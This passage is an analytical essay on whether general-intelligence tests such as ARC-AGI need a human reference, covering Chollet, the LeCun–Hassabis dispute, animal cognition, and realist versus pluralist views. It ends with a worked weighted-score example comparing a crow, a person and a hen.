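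Human time remains useful for longer as a unit of measurement, because a system's time horizon could be as long as a year. But the comparison fails for tasks that no person has ever finished. For example, nobody can say how many hours a mathematician needs to prove a theorem that no mathematician has proved.

ARC-AGI-3 could also be scored without its human baseline. For each game, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need to win. Measuring how far a system is from that minimum would show whether one model learns faster than another, even when both beat every person. Scores would no longer depend on how the people in San Francisco played, although people would still have designed the games and be able to solve them.

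Comparing machines with people is still useful in practice. An employer choosing between a person and a machine wants to know how the two compare on that job, including on cost, and could not learn this from an absolute score.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. ARC Prize aims to measure the gap between AI and people, so each version of the test is useful only until AI systems close the part of the gap it covers.

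## Whether the human reference can be dropped

François Chollet thinks any useful test of general intelligence must use humans as its reference. Others want a reference that favours no species. The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the idea that human intelligence is general.

### Chollet's argument for a human scope

Chollet's argument has four steps:

1. No method beats the others when every possible problem counts equally, so a system can do better than chance only by suiting some problems more than others.
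2. Any claim that a system is general therefore needs a scope.
3. Nothing makes one scope objectively more valuable than another, and we wouldn't even recognise a system as intelligent if its scope had no overlap with ours.
4. The tasks that matter to people are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

He concludes that researchers should aim for human-like intelligence and measure progress against people. He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value.

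Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so we could extract a general factor of fitness just as psychologists extract *g*. But even the fittest person would die on the surface of Venus. Human bodies evolved on the African savannah but can also climb Everest, so they are general in a limited sense, and he thinks human minds are too.

His evidence for this is good. People are excellent at packing flat shapes together, worse with solid ones and helpless in four dimensions. They can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. The two puzzles differ by one word, but only the first resembles a problem our ancestors faced.

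The first two steps show that we need some scope, but not that it has to be the human one. Chollet notes that the tasks our universe presents are not an even sample of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter similarly answer critics who think the no-free-lunch theorem rules out universal intelligence by pointing out that their formula doesn't count all environments equally. The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth step, which is a practical claim and could stop being true. The 2011 experiment in which people only tied with a simple learning program gives this claim some support, because the researchers used what they already knew about people to judge that the test had gone wrong.

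The fitness comparison also supports less than Chollet wants. The 100-metre sprint is a human event, but we time it in seconds, which work equally well for a greyhound. An intelligence test could likewise take its tasks from human life without using human performance as the unit or the pass mark.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, draws a different conclusion from the limits of human ability. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". That December he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which only seems general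 to us.

His main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search through many sequences of moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and he described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, or general-purpose computers. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

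The chess example is weak because it concerns level of skill, not breadth. Losing to a computer shows that people play chess far below the best possible standard, but a species could be mediocre at everything and still be very general. Chollet's route puzzle is better evidence for LeCun, because it shows a kind of task that people can hardly do at all. Hassabis's list of inventions is good evidence of breadth, since evolution can't have selected our ancestors for designing aircraft. However, it lists only successes, and we seldom notice tasks that nobody can do.

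Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines can mean two things. If he means that a person with instructions and unlimited paper could carry out any computation, he is right, but a cheap laptop with unlimited storage could too. If he means that a brain could discover any computable pattern from data, he is claiming something that no Turing machine can do. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong, however much data it sees.

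LeCun and Hassabis both accept that finite systems specialise, so they still disagree only about whether people can learn a wide enough range of tasks to be called "general". LeCun is right if the range is all computable tasks, but Hassabis is right if it is the tasks of human civilisation, partly because people built civilisation around things they can do.

### Aiming at adaptability instead

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues have since proposed a replacement for AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They recommend aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share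 of possible problems, whatever they could do in theory.

Goldfeder and colleagues take a view close to Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficient learning, but they object to using people as the benchmark because it would limit tests to tasks and constraints that suit people. They also consider it a contradiction to call human intelligence "general" in a limited sense. That seems too strict, since we call a hospital general because it treats many kinds of illness, even though it provides only medical care.

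They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, since a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This would be a good objection if every task needed separate effort, but a system has to learn a pattern common to a million tasks only once. Legg and Hutter also give nearly all environments negligible weight, so an agent can score well without mastering most of them.

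Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a single system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it develops specialised parts. This exception makes the prediction hard to test. GPT-6 Astra did very well at both research mathematics and unfamiliar video games in 2026, but they could reply that the model must have developed specialised parts for each.

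Their proposal still uses human performance as a minimum standard, because the system has to exceed it at every human task. Outside the human range, the system only has to learn tasks that have "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say that the choice hardly affects their argument, but it does affect the measurement. If one system learns languages in a day and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster overall until we know how much each skill counts.

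### What human tests assume about the test-taker

The case for dropping the human reference begins with an assumption behind ordinary intelligence tests that may not hold for computers. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed in 2003 to call a system intelligent exactly when it does very well on every accepted test that psychologists use for people. Legg and Hutter object that using these tests means assuming the subject isn't just a collection of programs for answering common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person or an ape, but not for a computer, as the undergraduate's program that took IQ tests showed. Adding more tests would only reopen the question of which ones to include.

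Chess is the best-known case of wrongly assuming that a machine needs human abilities to do a human task. In 1973, the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that psychologists had found in chess players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a program would need them to win, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mostly by searching through moves very fast.

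Chollet uses the same history to argue for better human tests. He thinks chess failed as a test because programmers knew the task in advance, so he proposes new tasks that still fall within the human scope. This prevents programmers from building in the answers, but even a new task may have a shortcut that no person would take. A good score could then be much weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Testers can guard against this by checking, for each kind of system, whether success on the test predicts success on other tasks.

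Human standards also stop distinguishing between machines once they pass them, and people may then change the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and point out that chess was no longer seen as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. A defender could fairly answer that this was a correction, because Deep Blue had shown that chess needs less general ability than people thought. The failure to distinguish between machines above the standard is a more serious fault, but it comes from using percentiles and pass marks. A test that measured speed or errors on human tasks could still separate systems that were all better than any person.

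### Animals and the idealised human

People who judge intelligence by human standards have underrated animals most. Legg and Hutter warn that because people devise the tests, the tests may suit human senses, movements and motives. Chollet, although he defends a human reference, thinks people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in octopuses, dolphins and great apes. He observes that we readily see it in language and tool use, which resemble our own behaviour, but not in octopus camouflage, which is complex and highly adaptable.

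Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard for general intelligence, since they presumably have it too. People can't sense electric fields in water or use echolocation to communicate with dolphins. Judging other systems by our own specialities is as unfair as a dolphin thinking us stupid because we lack these abilities.

Another criticism is that researchers compare animals with an idealised human who doesn't exist. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", a combination of anthropocentrism and confabulation about how well people think. For example, hooded crows matched pairs of shapes by their relation and were right about three quarters of the time. A sceptic might say that real analogical reasoning would be more reliable, or that the birds may have used some simple visual cue. These objections are a reason to rank crows below people only if people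 who saw the same cards, without any instructions, would make fewer mistakes and use no such cue. Researchers shouldn't assume this without testing it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel find a similar double standard in judgements about machines. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and some critics conclude that the classifier never understood anything. Yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because optical illusions fool them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showing that the classifiers' mistakes aren't random, because the classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see.

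Those who want to keep the human reference have a good reply to the charge that it is idealised. They can test real people under the same conditions as the animal or machine. This makes the comparison fairer, but humans still choose the tasks.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people reason in a circle when they judge a species' success by technology and culture, which general intelligence produces, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. He suggests judging success by how long a species lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, although this compares a group of related genera with a single species. Klotz uses survival to question the value of intelligence, not to measure intelligence. As a criterion, survival does not favour human abilities, but it would be a poor measure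 of intelligence because an animal can survive for reasons as simple as a hard shell.

### One quantity or many

Some of these disputes come from a deeper disagreement about what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues describe two broad positions. Realists believe intelligence is a single capacity, which brains and programs have to different degrees, so we can in principle rank them all. Pluralists believe it is many capacities, each tied to a particular body and surroundings, with no common measure. Many researchers hold views between the two.

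The octopus shows how hard it is to settle the matter by example. Much of its neural processing happens in its arms, and pluralists see this as evidence that we can't separate an animal's intelligence from its body. Realists reply that a single computation can be spread over several places. Pluralists answer that this assumes what realists have to prove, that intelligence is a computation we can describe apart from the body.

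Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, as pluralism holds, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word doesn't help tell them apart. They suggest that pluralists might compare systems by other properties instead, such as efficiency or danger to others.

The two sides also interpret the same results from AI research differently:

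| Result | Realist interpretation | Pluralist interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve steadily on many tasks | Progress towards one general ability | A better fit to the training data and benchmarks |
| A model suddenly gains an ability | A real leap in reasoning | An effect of scoring answers as simply right or wrong |
| A model fails at planning or physical common sense | A missing part that engineers can add | A basic difference from human thought |

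If realists and pluralists can each explain every result, more results of the same kind won't settle their disagreement. Realists look for competence across many domains and for principles that hold across species, while pluralists look for detailed explanations of how one ability works in its own setting. Success by either side would not refute the other.

Transfer would be a better test. Researchers could train several very different systems in one domain and measure how much they improve in unrelated ones. Pluralists would have difficulty explaining a large improvement that followed the same pattern in all the systems, while realists would have difficulty if even the most capable systems always needed separate training for each ability. When a failure disappears, that also counts against pluralists who said it was fundamental. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to nearly 100% during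 2026 is some evidence of this kind, though it is weaker if the models had practised on similar games.

Realists should also worry if rankings change with every reasonable choice of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to. They imagine a model of intelligence that sorts tasks into types, weights the types and gives some system a score of 3.56. There would always be another model, about equally plausible, that gives a very different score. They conclude that any single scale of general intelligence would be arbitrary.

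But even if a score is arbitrary, some comparisons need not be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If all reasonable weightings rank two systems the same way, we can rank that pair, even if we can't rank every pair. This gives up the realist's single scale, but it also contradicts the strict pluralist's view that such comparisons are meaningless.

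### If people scored low

Legg and Hutter allowed that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms on their measure. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, goes further and argues that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated program chosen at random, and would therefore probably score very low on the scale that AIXI tops. This doesn't follow, because that scale gives complicated programs almost no weight. Most of the score comes from very simple environments, where Legg and Hutter expect people to do well.

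In the comments, Wei Dai objected that no system with limited computing power could predict such programs. He added that people have learned hundreds or thousands of specialities, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce a species specialised in any of them. The post's author replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last. If so, people could be extremely successful yet still be far from the top of an absolute scale.

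It would not be surprising if people scored far below AIXI, which is a theoretical upper limit. It would be more troubling if they scored below a system that we consider far less capable. We would then have to decide whether we had learned something about people or shown that the definition is wrong.

Chen's account of definitions, taken from Carnap, suggests how to decide. Zoologists were right to exclude whales from the fish. Similarly, we could accept a definition that ranked people below a simple program, and call the ranking a discovery, if the definition ranked most other systems sensibly and the surprising result had consequences we could check. For example, the program might beat people at new tasks chosen without either in mind. If the ranking predicted nothing outside the test, we should conclude that the definition measures something other than intelligence.

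By this standard, the 2011 tie between people and Q-learning was not a discovery about general intelligence, because Q-learning can't go on to learn a language or a trade. The tie may still show how people cope with small abstract worlds in which nothing has a meaning. But we shouldn't reject every definition that ranks people low, because we would then be requiring a high human score without saying so, and the definition would no longer be independent of people.

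Another possibility is that "intelligence" covers two things, success across all computable environments and success in the kind of world that people and animals live in. Chen explains that Carnap found a similar split in "probability", which scholars used both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Each needed its own definition, and no broader concept covered both. If the same is true of intelligence, people could score low on one kind and high on the other without either definition being wrong. Hassabis draws a similar distinction between universal and general intelligence.

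### Choosing another scope

If a claim of generality needs a scope, we could choose one that is neither all computable environments nor human life. We could include only what the laws of physics allow, which seems neutral, but this would exclude little. A four-dimensional maze can't exist as a building, but it can exist as a computer game, and so can any other computable environment that fits into a real computer. We would therefore have to weight environments by how common they are. If we did this by volume, nearly all the weight would go to almost empty space, where any agent would have little to do.

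We could instead judge each system in the situations it will face. This would suit someone buying a robot for a particular warehouse, but it is a poor basis for comparison, because even a thermostat would get the highest score. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that judging a system only in relation to its own surroundings means comparing it with itself.

Ben Goertzel's formal account of real-world intelligence is more promising. He holds that AGI is not intrinsically tied to human characteristics, and he lets the evaluator state which environments and goals count:

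Intelligence = Σ (weight of environment) × (weight of goal in that environment) × (how well the agent achieves the goal)

As in his entropy measure of breadth, the weights depend on how likely each environment and goal is. Suppose we compare a crow, a person and a hen in three situations, with invented figures:

| Situation | Weight in a crow's life | Weight in a person's life | Crow | Person | Hen |
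|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden food | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Getting round an obstacle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bargaining over a price | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

With the crow's weights, the crow scores 0.81, the person 0.48 and the hen 0.26. With the person's weights, the person scores 0.79, the crow 0.33 and the hen 0.18.

Stating the weights doesn't make them neutral, since somebody still has to decide whose life they come from. If we took them from paid human work, we would be back to the human scope, and if every animal counted equally, insects and worms would determine most of them. But anyone who disagrees with the weights can replace them and see which results change. In this example, whether the crow or the person scores higher depends on whose life the weights come from. The hen doesn't beat the crow under any weights, because the crow does at least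 as well in all three situations.
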